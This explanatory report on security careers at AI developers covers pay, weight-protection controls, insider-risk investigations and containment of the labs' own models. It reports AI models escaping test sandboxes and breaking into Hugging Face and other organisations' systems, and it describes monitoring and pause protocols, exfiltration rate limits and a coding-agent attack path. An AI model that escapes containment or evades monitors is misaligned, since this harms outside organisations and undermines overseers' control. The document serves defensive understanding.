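The pay is very high. The next table gives advertised base salaries, before shares and bonuses. The figures for Anthropic's engineers come from *Anthropic Jobs*, and those for its compliance staff come from its own adverts for a compliance specialist and a public-sector equivalent. The OpenAI figures come from investors' reposts of its adverts: *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, *Data Center Security Engineer* (2026) and *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Security* (2025). They apply to San Francisco, Seattle and New York.

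| Job | Employer | Advertised base pay |
|---|---|---|
| Security compliance, public sector | Anthropic | $255,000–$270,000 |
| Security compliance | Anthropic | $270,000–$345,000 |
| Data centre security engineer | OpenAI | $293,000–$385,000 |
| Offensive security engineer | Anthropic | $300,000–$320,000 |
| Detection and response engineer | Anthropic | $300,000–$405,000 |
| Senior software security engineer | Anthropic | $320,000–$405,000 |
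| Infrastructure security engineer | OpenAI | $325,000–$405,000 |
| Senior software security engineer, higher ("staff") grade | Anthropic | $405,000–$485,000 |
| Hardware security engineer | Anthropic | $405,000–$485,000 |
| Offensive security engineer, AI agents | OpenAI | $405,000–$490,000 |

Location makes a difference. For the data centre job, OpenAI's top figure falls from $385,000 to $308,000 in its cheapest American pay zone.

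*Anthropic Jobs* also gives an average of $381,000 for the 20 openings with published pay, with a range of $230,000 to $850,000. The lowest figure is for an investigator of cyber misuse and the highest is for researchers who test models for dangerous abilities, both outside the security team. The ten jobs that protect the company pay from $300,000 to $485,000, and the midpoints of their pay bands average $376,000.

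At OpenAI, protecting the company can pay better than building security products for customers. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Cyber Frontier* (2026), an advert from the applied AI department, offered $230,000 to $325,000. The lowest salary advertised for an infrastructure security engineer was also $325,000. The adverts may be aimed at people with different amounts of experience, which would explain some of the gap.

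Other AI firms pay less. Fast AI Jobs, a recruitment site that reposted Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer* (2026), calculates median pay of $210,000 from 112 adverts for security engineers. The lowest starting figure for an engineer at Anthropic is more than 40% higher. Some of the 112 jobs are presumably more junior, so Anthropic's premium for the same person is probably smaller.

Government cannot easily match these salaries. Federal law caps the General Schedule, the main pay scale for American civil servants, at a little under $200,000, although some agencies have special arrangements that let them pay cyber specialists more. The lowest-paid job in the table starts at $255,000. An experienced engineer who leaves a developer for an ordinary federal post might give up half their salary, not counting any shares.

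The board also has fewer government posts. In the 2026 analysis, public institutions had 386 postings, more than half of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, and the most common skills were policy and research. In November, 80,000 Hours listed 15 roles across the US government and 14 across the UK government outside the Institute, including jobs in biosecurity. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies have their own recruitment channels, so the board is a poor measure of what they need.

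Non-profits have the same difficulty with pay, as Open Philanthropy's failed search showed. They can offer more freedom to choose problems that developers neglect, but a candidate with a mortgage in San Francisco may reasonably decide this isn't enough.

### How large the teams have become

The clearest record of growth is Ladish's account of Anthropic's security team, which had a few dozen members in February 2024 and planned to double. If it did, it would have reached between 50 and 100 people. The team may well be larger now, because the plan is almost three years old and the company has grown enormously since.

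Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, an undated guide for job candidates hosted outside the company's own site, describes nine specialised security groups but gives no headcounts. There are separate groups for application security, developers' tools, identity and secrets, operating systems, and hardware, as well as compliance and IT. In 2022, two part-timers had to cover as much of this work as they could.

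Job openings are a poor substitute for headcounts. Two dozen adverts could mean that a team of 50 is growing by half or that a team of 200 is replacing the people who left. The 80,000 Hours job board is also not a reliable measure of how fast demand for security people is growing. It posted an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, a rise of 67%, but these figures cover every kind of AI work it lists, and the organisation had also become better at finding jobs.

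## What security engineers do inside an AI developer

About half of the security openings at Anthropic and OpenAI were for people who build technical controls or watch for intruders. Much of their work would be familiar to anyone who has worked in bank security. Unusually, though, they guard a handful of enormous files that many people and programs have good reason to use every day.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one company's controls in some detail. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own standard for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, was that capable, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the standard as a precaution. One part of the standard covers misuse of the model by customers,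 and the other covers theft of its weights.

ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. Neither aims to stop state hackers who single out the company, but ASL-3 is weaker against insiders. SL3 should stop an employee with legitimate access, whereas ASL-3 does not cover employees who can get into the systems that process the weights, even though they have the best opportunity to steal them.

Anthropic's engineers began by listing six ways an attack might start, spread or succeed. For each, the table gives one of the company's controls and who would normally be responsible for it, though job titles vary between employers.

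| What an attacker might do | One of Anthropic's controls | Who usually builds or runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Take over an employee's laptop or phone | Only approved programs run | Corporate security engineer |
| Tamper with a supplier's software | Checks on outside code, signed builds | Engineer for developers' tools |
| Break into an office or coerce staff | Layered office security, guest management | Physical security team |
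| Attack servers in the cloud | Separated networks, standard settings | Infrastructure security engineer |
| Turn limited access into wider access | Approval by two people | Identity engineer |
| Carry the data out | Limits on outbound traffic | Infrastructure engineer, with detection and response |

These were among more than 100 new controls. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related jobs, just inside the 5–10% expected under the standard.

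### From the training cluster to the customer

A large training run can take months. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights so far, in case something crashes, so there are weights to steal well before there is a product. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* ranks unreleased weights among the most important things to protect in the company's research systems.

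Infrastructure security engineers decide where the copies may be stored and which machines can reach them. They encrypt the storage and divide the network into segments, so that someone who breaks into the meeting-room booking system cannot reach the training cluster from there. They also review changes to cloud settings, because one mistake can open a segment to everyone.

Identity engineers build the systems that check who people are and what they may do. Anthropic's staff log in with a physical key, which is much harder to steal remotely than a password, and their role determines what they can access. Access to the model weights also requires two-party control, which Anthropic's *Frontier model security* announced in July 2023. The employee must log in with the key, give a reason, and have a second person approve the request at the time. The permission expires after a limited period.

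A thief who takes over one account therefore still doesn't have the weights. The procedure also helps the people watching for intruders, because few employees have access at any moment and each has given a reason. It works less well if requests become so common that colleagues approve them without reading them. A good identity engineer tries to make requests rare, usually by building tools that let researchers run a model without access to the weights file.

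Corporate security engineers look after laptops and phones. At Anthropic, these devices run only programs on an approved list, and monitoring software checks for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic says only that this combination blocks "less sophisticated malware". Researchers probably notice the list more than most controls, because a new tool won't run until someone approves it. Part of the work of maintaining the list is therefore helping colleagues with their requests.

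An attacker who can change the code that handles the weights doesn't need direct access to them, because a few extra lines could send a copy elsewhere. For its most sensitive code, Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on every change, assigns a team to own each critical part, and requires extra reviews for some changes. Other engineers check the outside software this code depends on and make sure the program that runs is the one the reviewers approved.

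When the model is ready, its weights go to the machines that serve customers, often in a cloud company's data centre. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including access approval, records of who did what, and tests by hired attackers. Confidential computing would let a developer rely less on trusting a partner, but the partner's hardware has to support it. Application security engineers work on the programs that customers can reach and try to prevent flaws in them from exposing the weights.

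Detection and response engineers collect records from every system in one place, write rules that raise an alarm when something looks wrong, and plant honeypots, which are fake files or servers that no honest employee has any reason to open. When an alarm goes off, they work out whether it is real, cut off the account or machine, and find out what the intruder reached. AI now does much of the initial sorting of these alarms. Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that AI handles almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person sees them, while people still make the decisions with the most serious consequences. He was also recommending OpenAI's products in that essay, but the change he described in the job is real.

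### A speed limit for stolen weights

One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the places where model weights are stored. Anthropic described it as more unusual and experimental than the others.

A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second can send that file in about 27 minutes. If engineers cap the connection at 10 megabits a second, which is a thousand times slower, the transfer takes about 18.5 days. The table adds other speeds and compares the weights with a one-megabyte folder of research notes and code.

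| Limit on outbound traffic | Time to send the weights (2 terabytes) | Time to send the notes (1 megabyte) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | Under a hundredth of a second |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | Under a tenth of a second |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | Under a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 8 seconds |

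The limit only slows the theft, giving defenders 18.5 days to notice it. RAND's SL4 attackers have a year, so they could easily wait that long if nobody was watching. The control is useful only if unusual traffic sets off an alarm and someone has the authority to cut the connection. Anthropic's goal was a limit so low that its staff would very probably notice a thief before the copy was complete. In 2025 it expected to reach that goal "over time", and it gave no figure for its existing limit.

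The limit does not protect short secrets, as the last column shows. Even at one megabit a second, a thief can copy the notes in eight seconds, and the transfer is too small to trigger an alarm for large transfers.

Thieves can also shrink the file by storing each number in half a byte, which loses some quality but cuts the transfer from 18.5 days to 4.6. They might use several connections at once, so the cap has to apply to their total, not to each one. They might also carry a hard drive out of the building, which guards have to prevent.

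Serving customers also makes the limit hard to apply. A 750-word answer takes up about 4.5 kilobytes, so a 10-megabit-per-second connection could carry nearly 280 of them a second. A service that sends a hundred times as many needs about a gigabit per second, and a thief who could use that whole connection could copy the weights out in an afternoon. Engineers can set a very low limit around storage, but they need another way to guard the connection to customers, such as letting only text through.

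Launching a model is harder still, because the developer has to send the full 2 terabytes to each data centre that will run it. The limit therefore needs an exception for the kind of transfer it is meant to prevent, and engineers have to guard that exception.

The limit is still a good idea because it takes advantage of the weights' size. Anthropic also found that engineers had to learn what data was leaving the company's systems, and why, in order to set the limit, and that this helped them detect other attacks. Anthropic described the limit as a step towards keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection.

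### Why a laboratory is hard to lock down

Standard security practice is to give people access only to what their job requires. This works best when jobs are predictable, and research jobs aren't. OpenAI's account of its research systems likewise describes experiments as varied and quick to change. A researcher investigating a strange result may want to look at another team's data the same day, and will not know in advance which data. If permission takes two days, the researcher will ask for permanent access to everything or find a way around the control.

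Anthropic's May 2025 list of unfinished work starts with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Such exceptions presumably arose because people needed them to do their work. An engineer can write a strict rule in an hour, but rebuilding the tools so that people can follow it may take months. Applicants from conventional security who are used to enforcing rules may find that most of the job is rebuilding tools.

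The pace of development causes a similar problem. AI developers change their code many times a day, and each review takes a colleague's attention. Anthropic reserved the extra reviews for sensitive code and used Claude to help people check routine changes. It reported that this had not slowed engineers down significantly, but gave no measurements.

Coding agents make both problems worse, since they often work with the permissions of the employee who uses them. In September 2026 Hacktron, a security start-up, disclosed that it had used a bug in OpenAI's public discussion forum to reach the company's internal code in under 72 hours. Plumb (2026) outlined the attack in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*. A fault in OpenAI's login system let the researchers use the forum to take over an employee's account, and the employee only needed to have logged in to the forum at some point. The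 account's coding agent had access to a monorepo, a shared repository that holds the code for many projects, which gave the researchers access too. They proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code. OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed the login fault about 14 hours after they reported it.

The episode shows how much one employee's account can access, but it isn't evidence that the researchers could have reached any weights, because they didn't test how much further they could go. Companies can require a colleague's approval before a change takes effect, which offers some protection against sabotage. But approval of changes doesn't prevent the theft of algorithmic insights, because a thief only needs to read them. As Plumb pointed out, the usual tools cannot let an agent read one part of a shared repository while hiding another.

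Erik Avakian, a former CISO for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that security teams should start by finding out which login each agent uses and what it can reach. He would give each agent its own identity, short-lived credentials and the narrowest permissions possible. Code that needs very different protection may have to go into separate repositories. This is sensible advice, but limiting what a coding agent can see makes it less useful, because its usefulness depends largely on seeing how all the code fits together. At a company whose agents write most of its code, splitting up the repository affects productivity as well as security, and security engineers will have to argue for it.

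Some lapses have nothing to do with AI. In March 2026 *Fortune* found that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone with some technical knowledge could fetch them. They included details of an unreleased model and a private retreat for chief executives. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the tool that ran the company's website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and staff appeared to have forgotten to do so. Anthropic blamed human error and said the files did not involve its core infrastructure, customer data or security architecture.

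That may well be right, and draft blog posts are far less sensitive than model weights. But the same company that required two people to approve access to its models left a default setting in its publishing software unchecked. Keeping a list of such tools and checking their settings is dull work, but an outsider needs little skill to exploit a tool that everyone has forgotten.

### Containing the company's own agents

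In May 2025, Anthropic considered attacks by criminals, terrorists, spies, activists and employees, but not by its own models. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff did not know for several days, Perrigo reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026). From then on, containing a company's own agents was plainly part of the security engineer's job.

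Within days of OpenAI, Anthropic reported similar incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It had reviewed its test records and found three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and then got into another organisation's systems without permission. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

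OpenAI first treated its incident mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* later attributed it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Both descriptions are fair. Alignment researchers may one day train models that don't do this, but for now security engineers have to assume that some models will.

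Security engineers contain AI agents with familiar tools, including separated networks, narrow permissions and good records. An agent's misbehaviour is harder to distinguish from legitimate activity than an outside intruder's, because the agent starts inside the network and runs code as part of its ordinary work.

Inattention was a large part of what went wrong in July. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. Drawing on the company's own technical report, she later reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue.

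OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes the company made by mid-August. OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then examined each kind of work before allowing it to resume. Code written by a model now has to run in a stronger sandbox, an isolated space that limits what a program can access. Engineers rearranged the networks so that one break-in should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. They also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of permanent permissions.

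The monitoring changed most. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look at what the model did and, where available, its reasoning. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then had 30 minutes to establish that the alert was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were to pause the work.

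In those two half-hours, an agent sending out a model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer 4.5 terabytes, more than two copies of the trillion-parameter model. At 10 megabits per second, it would send about 0.2% of one copy. The monitoring was therefore fast enough to protect the weights only if an outbound limit was slowing the agent down, and the limit depends on the monitoring too.

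OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it covers. Constantin slightly overstated this by calling it a fifth of the machine, since the figure does not apply to all of the company's computing. The company also paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and put its largest planned run of this kind on hold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had already stopped work on Astra, a forthcoming model, on 7 August wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI could not rule out that it had critical hacking abilities.

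By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the response no longer depended on people reaching a decision in half an hour. Research models train without live internet access. If one gets online anyway, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A central control system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of receiving the instruction. If the control system fails, frontier research models stop as well, so an ordinary fault can now interrupt research. Stopping is the right default for something this dangerous, but it means the engineers who run the control system have to be very good at keeping it running.

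These are OpenAI's own accounts, and it had good reason to sound reassuring after the events of that summer. But it also disclosed a second failure, two months after the first and after a great deal of expensive work on isolation. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI's monitors caught it, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI does not claim that its isolated environments are impossible to escape, and it now has teams of its own models try to escape them.

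### What Anthropic's later policies changed

Under the policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic promised not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had the required protections in place. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the rewrite the most significant update yet. The new version separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that the least careful developers would set the pace if one careful developer paused while others carried on.

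The practical change was smaller for the engineers who guard the weights. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections but says that "specifics may change". The 2025 list therefore indicates the minimum strength of the company's defences but may no longer describe the individual controls. SL4 is still only a recommendation for the industry, so Anthropic's engineers have no deadline for reaching it.

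The policy gives security engineers two new kinds of work once AI can automate research or greatly speed it up, and the company has started on at least one of them early. The first is "moonshot" projects to find unconventional ways to keep out the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic had chosen two of these projects and begun work on them by April 2026. The second is a planned search of the company's records, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything" and which requires central logs of all critical AI development. The logs would greatly help detection engineers, but they would also put a detailed account of how the company builds its models in one place, which would itself need protection.

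Engineers built many of the security controls at AI developers to stop thieves, but the controls now also help contain the developers' own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists sandboxes, the review of code changes and model weight security as ways to block harmful actions by the company's models.

Security work can now also delay a launch. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The six-week delay was partly to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address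 security* (2026).

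## Insider-risk and personnel security work

Employees can use the access they already have to do a lot of damage without breaking through the controls meant for outsiders. Insider-risk staff try to prevent this, whether employees act by choice, under pressure or by mistake.

Developers advertise few of these jobs. The specialist teams can be small because other departments do much of the work. The table shows how a large company typically divides it.

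| Step | Who usually does it | Useful background |
|---|---|---|
| Screening applicants | Recruiters, outside checking firms, personnel security specialists | Investigations, counterintelligence, employment law |
| Limiting access | Managers decide what a job needs; identity engineers enforce it | Security engineering, knowledge of how research teams work |
| Watching for unusual behaviour | Insider-risk analysts, with detection engineers | Data analysis |
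| Investigating | Insider-risk investigators, with lawyers and human resources | Police work, counterintelligence, digital forensics |
| Handling departures | Human resources, IT, the employee's manager, lawyers | Employment law, data analysis |

### Screening and access

Screening starts with checking that applicants are who they claim to be. Anthropic told investors in the filing for its November 2026 stock-market listing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026). The best-known impostors are North Korean programmers, who have taken remote jobs at American companies under stolen identities, mostly to earn money for their government. Most useful precautions are simple. A recruiter can look up a former employer's phone number independently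 instead of trusting the one on the CV, and require new staff to collect their laptops in person.

It is harder to judge whether a real person with a real career will stay honest. Investigators look for undisclosed outside jobs, money from foreign governments and lies about past work, but a clean record is weak evidence of how someone will behave later. Anthropic also warns in its filing that state-backed groups and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join, which no check on applicants can detect.

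Employment lawyers strongly influence what screening includes. An American employer needs an applicant's written consent before it buys a background report, and federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. Companies can still make some disclosures a condition of the job. Anthropic warns in its staff privacy policy that it may be unable to employ someone who withholds certain personal information.

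After someone joins, the insider-risk specialist helps decide which jobs need access to which secrets, and checks that people lose their old access when they change teams. OpenAI was lax about this for years, according to five people quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their job. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. The repository's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them.

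OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that its main repository contains no model weights. It has also restricted access to sensitive research. One of AsiaOne's sources said that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

### Two thousand pages in a year

Analysts who watch for unusual behaviour first work out what is normal for a person or team. They then look for changes, such as large downloads, interest in files far from the person's work, or transfers to a personal account.

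Insider theft can continue for months. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology to his personal Google cloud account, according to trial evidence reported in VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and later founded his own company.

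As plain text, two thousand pages take up about 6 megabytes. Even the strict limit of 10 megabits a second from the previous section would have delayed their transfer by only about five seconds. An analyst would have had a better chance of catching Ding by noticing where the files were going, or by learning about his other job.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. In August a federal judge acquitted him of the espionage charges but upheld the theft conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026; Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, which did not prove that he had deliberately worked with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing the remaining conviction (MLex,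 *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Ding wanted to build a business and told potential investors that he could copy and adapt Google's technology. People like him are probably easier to catch than trained spies, yet he was able to copy files for a year.

### A recorder behind a television

The most detailed public account of an investigation at an AI developer comes from the case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October 2026, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and the account below consists largely of allegations.

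Around 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that someone had hidden it there in toilet paper about two days earlier. Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

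On 5 October the engineer went into the room and appeared to look behind the television, according to the complaint as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device in San Francisco* (2026). The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his identity card and a similar recorder. OpenAI referred the matter to the FBI and fired him.

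Prosecutors also say the engineer had used a workplace tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and room calendars. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. Gioino reported in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026) that the FBI believes he used the chatbot to plan the recording. If so, an employer monitoring only his work accounts would have missed some of the evidence.

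Investigating a suspected bugging requires people who can search a room properly, read access logs and recognise when to call the police. It also requires a lawyer who can tell the guards whether they may open a bag. Human Resources Director's *OpenAI engineer charged with bugging executive conference room* (2026) treats the case as a problem for personnel managers too, since they share responsibility for who has access to what.

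It is much less clear why anyone would have planted the recorder. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for a new AI venture, and that he refused to leave OpenAI until his shares vested. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, when his parental leave was due to start, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). After his arrest, a Saudi military official allegedly paid for his family's flight.

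Alfozan's lawyer argued in a November motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that it was wrong to assume the investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The judge who granted bail cited a lack of evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Headlines that call him an alleged spy therefore overstate the charge.

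### The last weeks in a job

Departing employees need particular attention because they have a reason to take their work with them and little time left to do it. Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. A good departure process therefore reviews what the person did in the weeks before they gave notice. On the last day, the company collects devices, cancels logins and reminds the employee what they have promised to keep secret. It also has to shut off any AI agent that runs with the employee's permissions.

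California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A developer there can only try to stop departing employees from taking its secrets, and it may struggle to win in court if they do. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI over Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer whom it accused of taking trade secrets. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Chen noted in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* (2026) that the dismissal was with prejudice, which means xAI cannot bring the same claim again. The ruling did not decide xAI's separate suit against Li.

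Insiders may also want information about customers. In an older case, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, the US Department of Justice accused two Twitter employees of giving Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents. AI developers hold the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people, so they have at least as much reason to worry.

The next table gives the legal position in early December 2026. Alfozan's trial date comes from 凤凰网's Chinese news report *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), and the latest information on his bail comes from KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

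| Person and employer | Accusation | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | Passing users' data to Saudi officials | Convicted on several charges in August 2022 |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China | Theft conviction stands, under appeal; acquitted of espionage |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Taking trade secrets | xAI's suit against OpenAI dismissed; that ruling did not decide the claim against Li |
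| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Hiding a recorder in a conference room | Charged, pleaded not guilty; trial due in January 2027; free on $1 million bond, which prosecutors want revoked |

### Recruits from the intelligence services

Developers have started hiring people who used to do this work for governments, which leaves governments with fewer experienced staff. In November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic had hired from the American intelligence services for "internal risk" posts, which involve watching its own staff. Constantin, who summarised the article, adds that Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

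The companies are changing their buildings too. OpenAI has turnstiles and separate areas for private and public meetings. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The newspaper based its account of the companies' plans on a person familiar with each of them, but the named appointments make it fairly clear that the companies are tightening security.

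Counterintelligence officers know how foreign services recruit, which usually takes patience and starts with something harmless. For example, a prince who offers an engineer a job at a new national AI company may be trying to recruit a spy or may only want to hire an engineer. Someone who has spent years on such cases is better placed to tell the difference than a software engineer with a list of suspicious words.

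They also have to unlearn some habits. At an intelligence agency, nearly everyone has agreed to intrusive vetting to get a security clearance, and the FBI can seek a warrant. Company investigators have only an employer's powers, and many of the people they monitor joined because they liked an open research culture. Mahairas had been in his post for over a year when OpenAI's staff found the recorder. They didn't stop someone from planting it, but finding it within about two days is a respectable result.

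### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff and five of them are stealing secrets. The developer has a test that flags 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and the test is probably more accurate than any that exists.

- True alerts: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- False alerts: 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50
- Share of alerts that are right: 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 50) ≈ 8%

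About eleven out of every twelve people flagged are innocent. Honest employees outnumber thieves by 999 to 1, so even a small false-positive rate flags more honest employees than thieves. The table shows the effect of changing one factor.

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| The test catches every thief | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of honest staff | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
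| The company has only one thief | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| It covers only the 200 people with access to the most valuable secrets, two of them thieves | 1.8 | 2 | 48% |
| It covers only 20 people seen near a bugged room, one of them responsible | 0.9 | 0.2 | 83% |

Reducing false alarms greatly improves the quality of the alerts, while catching more thieves barely improves it. Data analysts in these teams should therefore spend much of their time finding out why honest people trigger alerts. Limiting access also helps because it leaves fewer people to watch, although in this example the three thieves outside the group of 200 go unwatched.

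The last row shows why a physical clue is so valuable. Asking which of 5,000 employees might be disloyal produces mostly false leads, but once staff have found a recorder, they can ask who was near the television. Alfozan's searches for room calendars would have meant very little on their own, since people who book meetings run the same searches every day.

Investigators also have limited time. A two-hour first look at each of the roughly 54 alerts would take one person about three weeks, and a 40-hour investigation of each would take more than a year. Most alerts should therefore get a brief, discreet check against information the company already has, such as whether the employee recently changed projects.

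A second test can narrow the list further. If it keeps 90% of the thieves and only 5% of the innocent people on the list, about four thieves and two or three innocent people remain, and 62% of the alerts are right. But the two tests together miss about one thief in five. The second test also has to use different evidence, because a test that checks for working late would also flag an employee already flagged for downloading files at night.

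The figures so far are for a single run. If the company runs the first test every month and false alarms occur at random, it will wrongly flag about 570 honest employees at least once in a year. In practice, the test would probably flag the same people repeatedly, especially those who travel often or read widely outside their own project.

These numbers are also a reason not to handle alerts about employees the way one handles alerts about AI agents. OpenAI's August rule pauses an AI agent's work after a serious alert unless staff can quickly rule out a false alarm. This is sensible for a model, because a pause does it no harm, but the same rule applied to employees could suspend eleven innocent people for every thief. Anthropic's planned search of its records will need different rules for people and for AI.

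A company can measure its false alarms fairly well by following them up, but it has little idea how many thieves it misses. It may have confirmed only two or three cases in its history, so it has reason to question a supplier who promises to catch 90% of malicious insiders.

### Privacy, nationality and speed

This monitoring reduces the privacy of all employees, the great majority of whom will never steal anything. The records that help investigators identify a thief can also reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a job search. Several of the facts that look suspicious in the case against Alfozan, such as parental leave and a flight to his home country, would be ordinary in most employees' lives. Investigators are also a risk, because they can read more about their colleagues than almost anyone else at the company. A sensible company records every search investigators make and requires a second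 person to approve the most intrusive ones.

Nationality is a poor basis for suspicion, even though Ding is Chinese and Alfozan is Saudi. Suppose 1,500 of the 5,000 employees are foreign nationals, and four of the five thieves are among them. Watching every foreign national would put 1,496 innocent people under suspicion and still miss the fifth thief. American law also generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin.

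It would also be bad for recruitment. Developers depend heavily on researchers from abroad, and Anthropic listed American immigration policy as a risk factor in its stock-market filing, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (2026).

Foreign ties can still matter, because a government may threaten an employee's relatives at home. It is better to ask everyone about specific conflicts of interest and to make it safe to report being approached by a foreign official. Someone who expects to lose their job for reporting this will keep quiet.

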